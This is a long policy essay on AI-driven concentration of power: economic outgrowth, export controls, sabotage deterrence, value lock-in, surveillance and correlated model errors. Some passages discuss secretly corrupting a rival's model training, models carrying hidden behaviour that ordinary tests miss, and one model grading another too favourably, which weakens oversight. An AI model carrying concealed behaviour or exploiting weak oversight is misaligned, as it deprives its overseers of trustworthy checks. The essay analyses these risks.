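*The value of moral diversity*, by the research organisation Forethought, examines how many people, rather than how many states, should share power over the long-term future. It assumes that these people differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen living humans do.

In the main model, a few people are "bodhisattvas", after the Buddhist term for those who seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings. They want to use as much of the universe as possible for what is truly good. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible with that. Everyone else is an "easygoer", content with a good life in our own galaxy. Bodhisattvas and rivals therefore divide the distant resources, and the value of the future is the share that the bodhisattvas get.

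Let *p* be the proportion of bodhisattvas among people, *q* the proportion of rivals and *N* the number of people with power. When *N* is small, there is probably no bodhisattva among the powerholders, and each additional person is another chance to get one. Once *N* is large enough that the powerholders include many bodhisattvas and many rivals, the bodhisattvas' expected share levels off at *p*/(*p* + *q*).

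Forethought then adds destroyers, any one of whom could reduce the value of the future to zero, perhaps by triggering a catastrophe that spreads through space. If *d* is their proportion, the assumptions imply an expected value of

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group has no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. The table shows the results when bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one person in 10,000.

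| People with power | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

If some people are destroyers, the best number of people is about 27,000. Forethought used ranges rather than a single set of proportions. It guessed that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva, and that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. Under these guesses, adding people helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that.

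Sharing power may also let people jointly fund projects that nobody would fund alone. If a project is worth only a small fraction *m* as much to each person as their own favourite use of the money, nobody will pay for it alone. But if *N* people each contribute one unit, each gets a benefit worth *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* reaches 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* could be as low as one in a million, which would make groups of up to a million people useful.

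People may also think better about their values when they have equals who disagree with them. A lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, so going from one powerholder to ten or a hundred could help a lot. Larger groups are more likely to include someone with a rare but important moral insight, though Forethought expects this benefit to run out at around 10,000 people. Overall, it estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and one million.

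The range depends heavily on guesses, as Forethought stresses. If one person in 100 were a bodhisattva and one in 100 a rival, with one destroyer per million people, the formula would give a best number of about 500. If bodhisattvas and rivals were each one in a million, it would give about 550,000. Forethought thinks the true best number is probably above its range, partly because the model leaves out fairness and the likelihood that people who seize power will have bad motives. Forethought also thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much.

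The model does not imply that many states are better than one, since a democratic world republic could have billions of powerholders, while two hundred dictatorships would have about two hundred. It most clearly implies that a small group should not seize control of a country or the world. It also leaves out how a society corrects itself, because each person's values count only once, when people divide up the universe.

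### Many communities under one guarantor

Some philosophers have looked for a way to combine the variety of many societies with the order of a single one. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia". He thought no single community could be ideal for everyone, because people disagree about the best way to live. Under his framework, people could found whatever communities they liked and try to attract members. A community might impose rules far stricter than any Nozick would accept from a state, because its members would have chosen it and could leave.

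Nozick saw that real communities might attack their neighbours, refuse to let people go or hide from children how others live, so a central authority would have to settle disputes and enforce the right to leave. He wanted this authority to be a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else, so that people would be less tempted to capture it. But even a minimal state needs police and courts, and these are what a would-be dictator most needs, as Göring's takeover of the Prussian police showed. If Nozick's authority could no longer correct itself, it could stop people from leaving any of the communities.

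The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would spread power more widely. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as many islands of authority in a sea of mutual toleration. Groups may govern themselves by illiberal rules as long as people are free to leave. Kukathas distrusts a central power strong enough to reform oppressive groups, because it could impose its own mistakes on everyone. He had argued in 1992 that real freedom to leave depends on a wider society that will accept people who leave.

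Kukathas's archipelago is good at keeping some societies open but much worse at reopening one that has closed. People's right to leave a society depends largely on the other societies. If one closes, the rest can still take in anyone who escapes, but perhaps none is strong enough to make it let people leave. Okin's objection applies here too, since the people with the most reason to leave may be the least able to.

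A singleton could also maintain different societies within itself. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice, because it would only keep the peace and perform a few other basic tasks. It could enforce the right to leave far more reliably than any human police force. But if its goals were wrong, or became wrong, nobody could overrule it. It would fail Popper's test even if it governed well, because the people under it could not dismiss it.

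Bostrom also described a singleton with no central ruler, in which everyone follows a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it. Once enough people followed the code, it would be in everyone else's interest to follow it too. A usurper would have no central government to seize. But if the code contained a serious mistake, anyone who broke the code to correct the mistake would lose the favour of everyone else.

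States can instead agree with one another to guarantee their people's right to leave, without a government above them. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and an international court hears complaints against the states that have ratified it. Russia was one of those states until 2022, when the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the convention, expelled it for invading Ukraine. The protocol still protects people in most of the 46 remaining member countries, but Russians can no longer take new complaints against their government to the court.

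## Would advanced AI leave more than one independent power?

States can hold one another to agreements, or shelter one another's exiles, only while several of them are strong enough to refuse orders. Some researchers think advanced AI could put one country so far ahead that no other could resist it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If the leading country chose to leave the others alone, they would keep their own governments, but they would be independent only until it decided to interfere.

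Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines a peaceful route to domination, in which the country leading in AI grows until every other economy is tiny by comparison. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

### How one economy could outgrow the others

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would remain eight times as large.

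AGI could change this by letting countries turn output into workers. A country could spend its income on robots and AI systems, which would produce more income, which would pay for more robots. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

where *Y0* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of *k* times its current output. Suppose *k* is 0.01, time runs in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

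| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

The follower grows according to the same equation, yet its share of their combined output falls from a third to about 2 per cent. The equation implies that the leader's output would become infinite in year 50, so it can describe only a phase that ends when technology or resources reach their limits, and the gap may be enormous by then.

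As Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Many put AI's contribution at a few tenths of a percentage point a year, because regulation and tasks that are hard to automate hold back the rest of the economy. If they are right, a country would take a very long time to outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew at 3 per cent a year while everyone else grew at 2 per cent, it would need about 113 years to reach half.

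The economists base their caution on long experience with earlier technologies, none of which could do nearly all the work of the people improving it. But Davidson's argument depends on machines taking over physical labour as well as office work, and brilliant software alone would not produce the growth in the table.

### Trade, suppliers and partners

The follower in the table had nobody to trade with. Countries that trade freely share much of what makes them grow, so Davidson treats a trading bloc as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A lone leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

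Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot grow eightfold, but if American output rose from one third of everyone else's to eight thirds, the share would be about 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. If they outgrew the rest, the world could still have several independent powers, but all of them would be within that alliance.

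Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might have to fear one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. If the smallest possible majority does this each time, the process ends with two people. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc.

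Davidson doubts that this fear would hold them back. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might trust itself not to split, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away. He finds these two answers the most convincing. The first depends on the bloc's members continuing to share the ideology, and a member's next government may not. The second is sound as long as the government keeps control.

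No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, among many other suppliers. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leading country with more than half of world output would keep its share, and if its economy doubled every year, it would regain its old output in about 19 months. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

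This assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of it, while the others lost one third of theirs, its share of world output would fall to about 43 per cent. A supplier with no close competitor could also wait and sell to the country in second place. Foreign suppliers therefore protect other countries' independence, at least until the leader learns to replace those suppliers.

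### Can a leader keep its technology to itself?

Davidson considers technological diffusion, the spread of techniques by trade, copying, publication or theft, the most serious objection. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover, which is how China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades. An AI company can reveal a great deal by announcing what a new model does, and if it sells access, competitors can train their own models on the answers. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

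Commercial interest also spreads technology. American AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Workers in Germany might use an American model to learn how to build new kinds of robots in existing German factories, and those robots could build the next generation there. If the American government banned the sale of AI abroad, American companies would lose a great deal of money and perhaps lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

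Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc extending its existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group might also seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to enforce a trade ban that businesses would otherwise resist. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90 per cent of world output.

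A single company would find coordination easier but would start much smaller. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and then has nine months to overtake the $400 trillion elsewhere. Its capital would have to double every month. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, though he later came to think faster growth was more plausible. The company's home government would also have strong reasons to step in.

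AI could also make secrets easier to keep. Today thousands of engineers know how a leading company's technology works, and any of them may talk, change jobs or spy. If AI systems did the research, few people would need to know how it works. Copying might also be too slow to matter. Suppose the leader's research runs at 100 times today's speed, and human engineers abroad need a year to take apart and reproduce one of its products. By the time they finish, the leader will have made a century's worth of progress at today's rate.

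Followers with their own AI could also copy faster, so Davidson's objection holds if their AI is close behind the leader's but largely fails otherwise.

### How far behind are the followers?

The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's help. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes these models' scores on a common index and counts back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score.

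On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were also two to six months behind when they came out.

Other measurements show that the size of the American lead depends heavily on the model and the task. In April, CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and companies had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Kimi K3 appeared in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models at tasks such as developing software attacks.

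That gap narrowed too. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee published a joint report on Chinese AI. It cites an American developer's finding that by September, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release.

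A three-month lead would protect a leader very little in today's economy, but it could matter much more if growth sped up. If output doubled every year, the leader would produce about 19 per cent more than a follower on the same path 93 days behind. If output doubled every month, the leader would produce about eight times as much as the follower. So close competition today is weaker evidence than it seems that competition would stay close during very fast growth.

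The real lag may also be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company used its best model internally for six months before selling access to it, a follower three months behind the public version would be nine months behind the company. Keeping a model internal hides the lead and also slows copying, since outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use.

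Some of the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders' models, and a follower that needs those models to keep up is less independent than its test scores suggest. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect American models' answers and reproduce their abilities. The committee is arguing for tougher measures against China, and its report does not establish how well the Chinese companies would do without those answers. But Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

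### Export controls in both directions

Governments have begun to withhold access to the best models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the ban was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

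That is a point in favour of diffusion, but the episode also shows how quickly a government can interrupt it. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that, before the ban ended, the government was deciding which companies could use Anthropic's new models. They also report that OpenAI had agreed to let the government screen users of its new models. By October the administration had a framework for such decisions but had not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

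China may also restrict access. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. If both leading countries kept their best models at home, other countries could no longer turn to one when the other refused.

For now, Chinese AI models are spreading even within the United States. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used them for work such as customer assistance and programming. The models are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for such work. House committees want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

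These companies are less dependent on China than customers who rent a model over the internet, because China cannot switch off weights that an American company has already downloaded. But it can withhold the next version, and a model may contain faults or hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy describing a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meant to create lasting dependence. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

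### Acting before it is too late

A country that expects to fall hopelessly behind has reason to act against the leader while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The rival could use such an AI to dominate them, or it could lose control of the AI, which might then threaten them. To prevent this, the other powers could secretly corrupt the model's training or attack the data centres.

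The three authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If every government expects others to sabotage a bid for dominance, none will risk one, and more than one power survives. To keep the standoff stable, they want rivals to communicate, build data centres away from cities, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from those that only serve consumers.

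In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps. And a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack.

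His most important objection is to the comparison with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by striking first. Under the new proposal, safety depends on each side being ready to strike first. Mazarr and two colleagues had warned earlier that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Governments would also be acting on poor information. Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that satellites and spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much and is harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less money and equipment than they thought necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance in a given year that a rival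 is close to a breakthrough, and that spies would detect it 90 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Only about 27 per cent of their alarms would then be real.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. They may well be right about the impulse, but if so, the problem of false alarms is more urgent, because nervous governments would act on them even without an agreed system of deterrence.

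Sabotage may also only delay AI progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds it implausible that deterrence could halt that progress permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A delay could still preserve several powers if they used it to reach an agreement.

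Beliefs about a lead in AI may matter as much as the lead itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises at RAND in which participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it. Participants who thought the first to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

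A country that could survive coming second in the AI race would have less reason to panic. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and protects its own computers, prepares its infrastructure for attacks, and avoids falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience and countermeasures to AI-assisted weapons over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience suits a world of several powers better than sabotage does, because it does not require any of them to keep its data centres vulnerable. But it works only if defences can withstand an opponent with more advanced AI, and nobody knows how large a lead they could withstand.

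Followers could also combine. By Davidson's reasoning, countries that together produce more than half of world output could keep pace with a lone leader if they traded freely and had AI nearly as good as the leader's. Or they could join the leader in a shared project, such as the coalition of democracies that MacAskill favours. A shared project protects its members' independence only if they can carry on without the leader, so each would probably need a copy of the model and enough computers to run it. Relying on a single model would still expose them all to the same hidden faults.

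### Smaller states between two leaders

Most countries will never build a leading model, but they may still have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, and many others have skilled workers, minerals or factories that AI companies need. In Davidson's German example, the robots would be in Germany, and the German government could tax what they produced. But a country does not necessarily control what is on its territory. European companies built railways and mines in Africa and India without making the colonies independent, and a modern state might struggle to tax or regulate a company if the state's hospitals and army could not function without that company's AI.

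Poorer countries may also fall behind because they adopt machines later. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how much countries use them has widened. The same delay creates a larger income gap when growth is faster. If two otherwise identical countries are ten years apart, the one ahead is about 1.2 times as rich when both grow at 2 per cent a year, and more than five times as rich at 18 per cent, a rate that some economists have estimated for a fully automated economy.

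Rivalry between two leaders gives a smaller state some bargaining power, since it can threaten to switch to the other. Smaller states used to do this with weapons and aid, but Boix's history of the Cold War shows the limits, because patrons pushed many of their clients in the same direction. A state that runs its police, banks and schools on one leader's AI would find it even harder to change sides. The world could then have nearly two hundred governments but only two that could fail independently, and the earlier calculation showed that two give much less protection than five.

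Open-weight models let smaller states avoid some of this dependence. A country with its own computers can keep using models it has already downloaded, even if the United States and China both stop exporting new ones. It would gradually fall behind, but nobody could cut it off overnight, the way Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off in June 2026. Countries outside the United States and China produce more than half of the world's output, enough for a third bloc if they could pool their money, computers and research. Doing so would require the kind of coordination that Davidson doubts even the United States could manage.

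Anyone who wants to attack them can use the same downloads. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

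## Would a closed society still be correctable from outside once it had advanced AI?

Even if many states survive, they can reopen a closed society only if something inside it still responds to pressure. In the past something often did, because dictators grow old, soldiers refuse to shoot, and factories stop when workers leave. A government with AGI might have none of these weaknesses.

### Can a government keep the same aims for ever?

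In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would let people build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values "until an external source stops them".

Such an institution would have to preserve its founders' intentions. Written laws do this badly, because nobody can ask legislators who have died about cases they didn't foresee. A government could instead store and consult an AI that had studied the founders' aims in detail. Copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose the government kept three copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in a given year, and repaired any copy that disagreed with the other two. Two or more would fail in the same year only about three times in a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the government would need to keep them far apart.

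Continuing to act on the founders' values is harder than remembering them. AI systems that run a country must keep learning, and what they learn could change their aims. The three authors suggest that the institution could often restore its systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones, and start fresh copies of the original to judge hard cases. If some argument kept turning its systems against the founders' values, the institution could ban the subject, or even stop all progress in philosophy, and so survive by preventing the criticism through which a society finds its errors.

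Finnveden and his co-authors list four things that have destabilised governments in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. AI systems would not age, although ageing may matter less than people assume. Anders Sandberg estimated that without it, the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer. Loyal AI soldiers would neither launch a coup nor stand aside for one. If a regime could use AI to remove the internal causes of instability, its reopening would depend almost entirely on other states.

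The authors argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if it began with unchallenged power over the world, though they think less power could plausibly be enough. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill extends the argument to single countries. One country could lock in its own system while others remained independent, and that system could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or "was able to stably retain a share of global power". He imagines Stalin training AI copies of himself to fill every post in the leadership, the police and the army.

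A country with rivals would find it harder to preserve its values than a world government would. It could not safely halt research, because its neighbours would overtake it, and the more its AI systems learned, the more chances they would have to drift from those values. A regime with AGI might still avoid the exposure to foreign ideas that, in Caplan's view, had helped to change communist regimes. It could let its AI systems study foreign technology, keep the designs and erase everything else the systems had learned from that study.

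MacAskill also describes how temporary power could become permanent. Rulers who are safe for ten years can use that time to make themselves safe for the next twenty, and use those twenty to make themselves safe for the next forty. Suppose a closed state has a 5 per cent chance of reopening each year. If that chance stays the same, the state will almost certainly reopen within a century. If better AI halves the chance every ten years, the state has about a 36 per cent chance of never reopening.

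These arguments show what may be feasible, not what is likely. They depend on people learning to make AI reliably pursue the aims they give it. Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this step than of the others, and they also accept that hardly anyone may want to build a system they could not change if they changed their minds. MacAskill thinks some rulers probably will try to entrench themselves, as rulers often have. They will have more to gain from it if medicine lets them live much longer.

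### What if rulers no longer need their people?

Emigration and protest put pressure on rulers who need the people leaving or protesting. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. States wanted skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse orders.

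If AI did most of the work, a government could tax AI companies instead of wages and automate much of its army, police and civil service. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that machines would seize power. Politicians could still hold office and citizens could still vote, while officials relied on AI to write laws and stop unrest before it spread.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. A government that lives on oil money gains little by educating its citizens. The paper suggests watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

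A strike would not halt production if machines ran the factories. Emigration might also put less pressure on rulers. East Germany built a wall because it needed the people who were leaving, but a government that needed nobody might let everyone go. AI could therefore make escape easier while removing most of its effect on rulers. However, other countries would need fewer workers too, and Drago and Laine expect them to admit fewer immigrants.

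Oil states offer a partial test, and their outcomes differ widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor.

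Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Omanis lived far better than Equatorial Guineans, but they could not dismiss their ruler either. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, who could use it to identify plotters early and defeat an uprising with armed drones. They add that a ruler who buys peace with welfare can always return to repression.

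Norway avoided the resource curse, but it already had a stable democracy and a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If income from AI has the same effect, established democracies may cope, but closed societies may become harder to reopen.

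Some researchers dispute that oil makes countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the problem began only in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of AI income depends heavily on who collects it. A dictator who rents foreign models may be paying most of that income to their foreign owners.

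The comparison may also understate the danger. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. Every oil state also still needs soldiers, officials and workers, even if many of the workers are foreigners, and no existing country shows what happens when a ruler needs almost nobody.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. People act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise while their employers still need them. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest upheaval could come before the most advanced AI does.

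This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which hardly anyone resists, though he does not estimate how strong the resistance would be. The criticism is most reassuring about open societies, where people are free to organise. In a closed society, rulers can also act on what they expect and acquire the means of control before resistance begins.

### Does surveillance AI prevent protest?

Chinese police forces seem to buy AI partly to control protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

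They then tracked each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, from quarter to quarter, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures usually vary), purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

A changing local economy might cause both unrest and police spending. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days with protests elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38, which supports the view that unrest leads to the purchases.

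One study tested whether police AI reduces unrest by checking whether weather that usually brings more unrest had a smaller effect in places that already had more of the technology. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect local governments that like new technology.

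The reduction appeared only when protest was already likely. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had about as much unrest as the others. The estimate for AI without cameras is not very precise, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their data also predate the spread of language models that can read and summarise people's messages.

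Researchers found one early sign of the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer officers, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid-19 rules despite surveillance, some holding up blank sheets of paper to mock censorship. Within weeks the government dropped most of the rules, though by then the virus was spreading too fast to contain. Police later traced and questioned many of the protesters. The protests may have helped to correct a policy, but they gave people no way to remove the government that made it.

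Governments can also buy surveillance AI from abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, mainly through company announcements and news reports. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. Overall, mature democracies averaged 18 deals each, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies.

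The study compares Chinese and American sales of surveillance AI with their sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots, to account for some countries trading more overall. On this measure, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, while American sales did not favor weak democracies or autocracies.

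Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. The technology may have contributed to the decline, or rulers already tightening control may have bought it as one tool among several. In either case, trade gave these governments a means of control, while the restoration claim relies on contact to bring pressure for openness.

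### Would different countries' AI make the same mistakes?

Governments that depend on the same AI could also fail together. Suppose five states each use a different model, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault serious enough to close the society that relies on it. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five societies close is one in 100,000. That chance rises to one in 100 if the five states share two models, and to one in ten if they all use the same one.

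Buying AI models from different companies may not make their faults independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, because each question had four possible answers. Models from the same company made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

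In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. When they had one model grade another's answers, it favoured models similar to itself. A government that uses a foreign AI to check its domestic one may therefore get a less independent opinion than it expects.

The similarity extends to questions with no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

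Some of this agreement is harmless. Models may give the same wrong answer to a test question because that answer is especially plausible, and sometimes the official answer is wrong. Two models that choose the same metaphor do not necessarily share a dangerous fault. But companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on answers from one another's models, so it would be rash to treat every supplier as independent.

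Shared errors would also weaken outside criticism. Hume expected rival nations to find the weak points in one another's ideas. If officials in Paris and Brasília ask similar models to assess a policy, both may miss the same flaw, and the foreign researchers who would otherwise have pointed it out may miss it too.

Dependence on foreign AI or chips gives outsiders one new means of pressure. A dictator who rents foreign AI can lose it overnight, and one who runs his own models still needs chips that few countries can make. But cutting off either is a sanction, and sanctions alone have a poor record. The dictator might also find another supplier or keep using models he has already downloaded.

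### How AI could help to reopen a society

Machine translation makes foreign knowledge easier to use. When eBay introduced a better system, exports through the site rose by 10.9 per cent, according to Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu (2019). People may be less eager for foreign news than for foreign goods, as the experiment with Beijing students showed, but those who do want it would no longer need to know the language.

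A person can also run a small open-weight model on a laptop with no internet connection. The model holds a great deal of outside knowledge, and a government cannot jam it the way it can jam a radio broadcast. Smugglers could carry it across a border on a memory stick, as they have carried South Korean dramas into North Korea.

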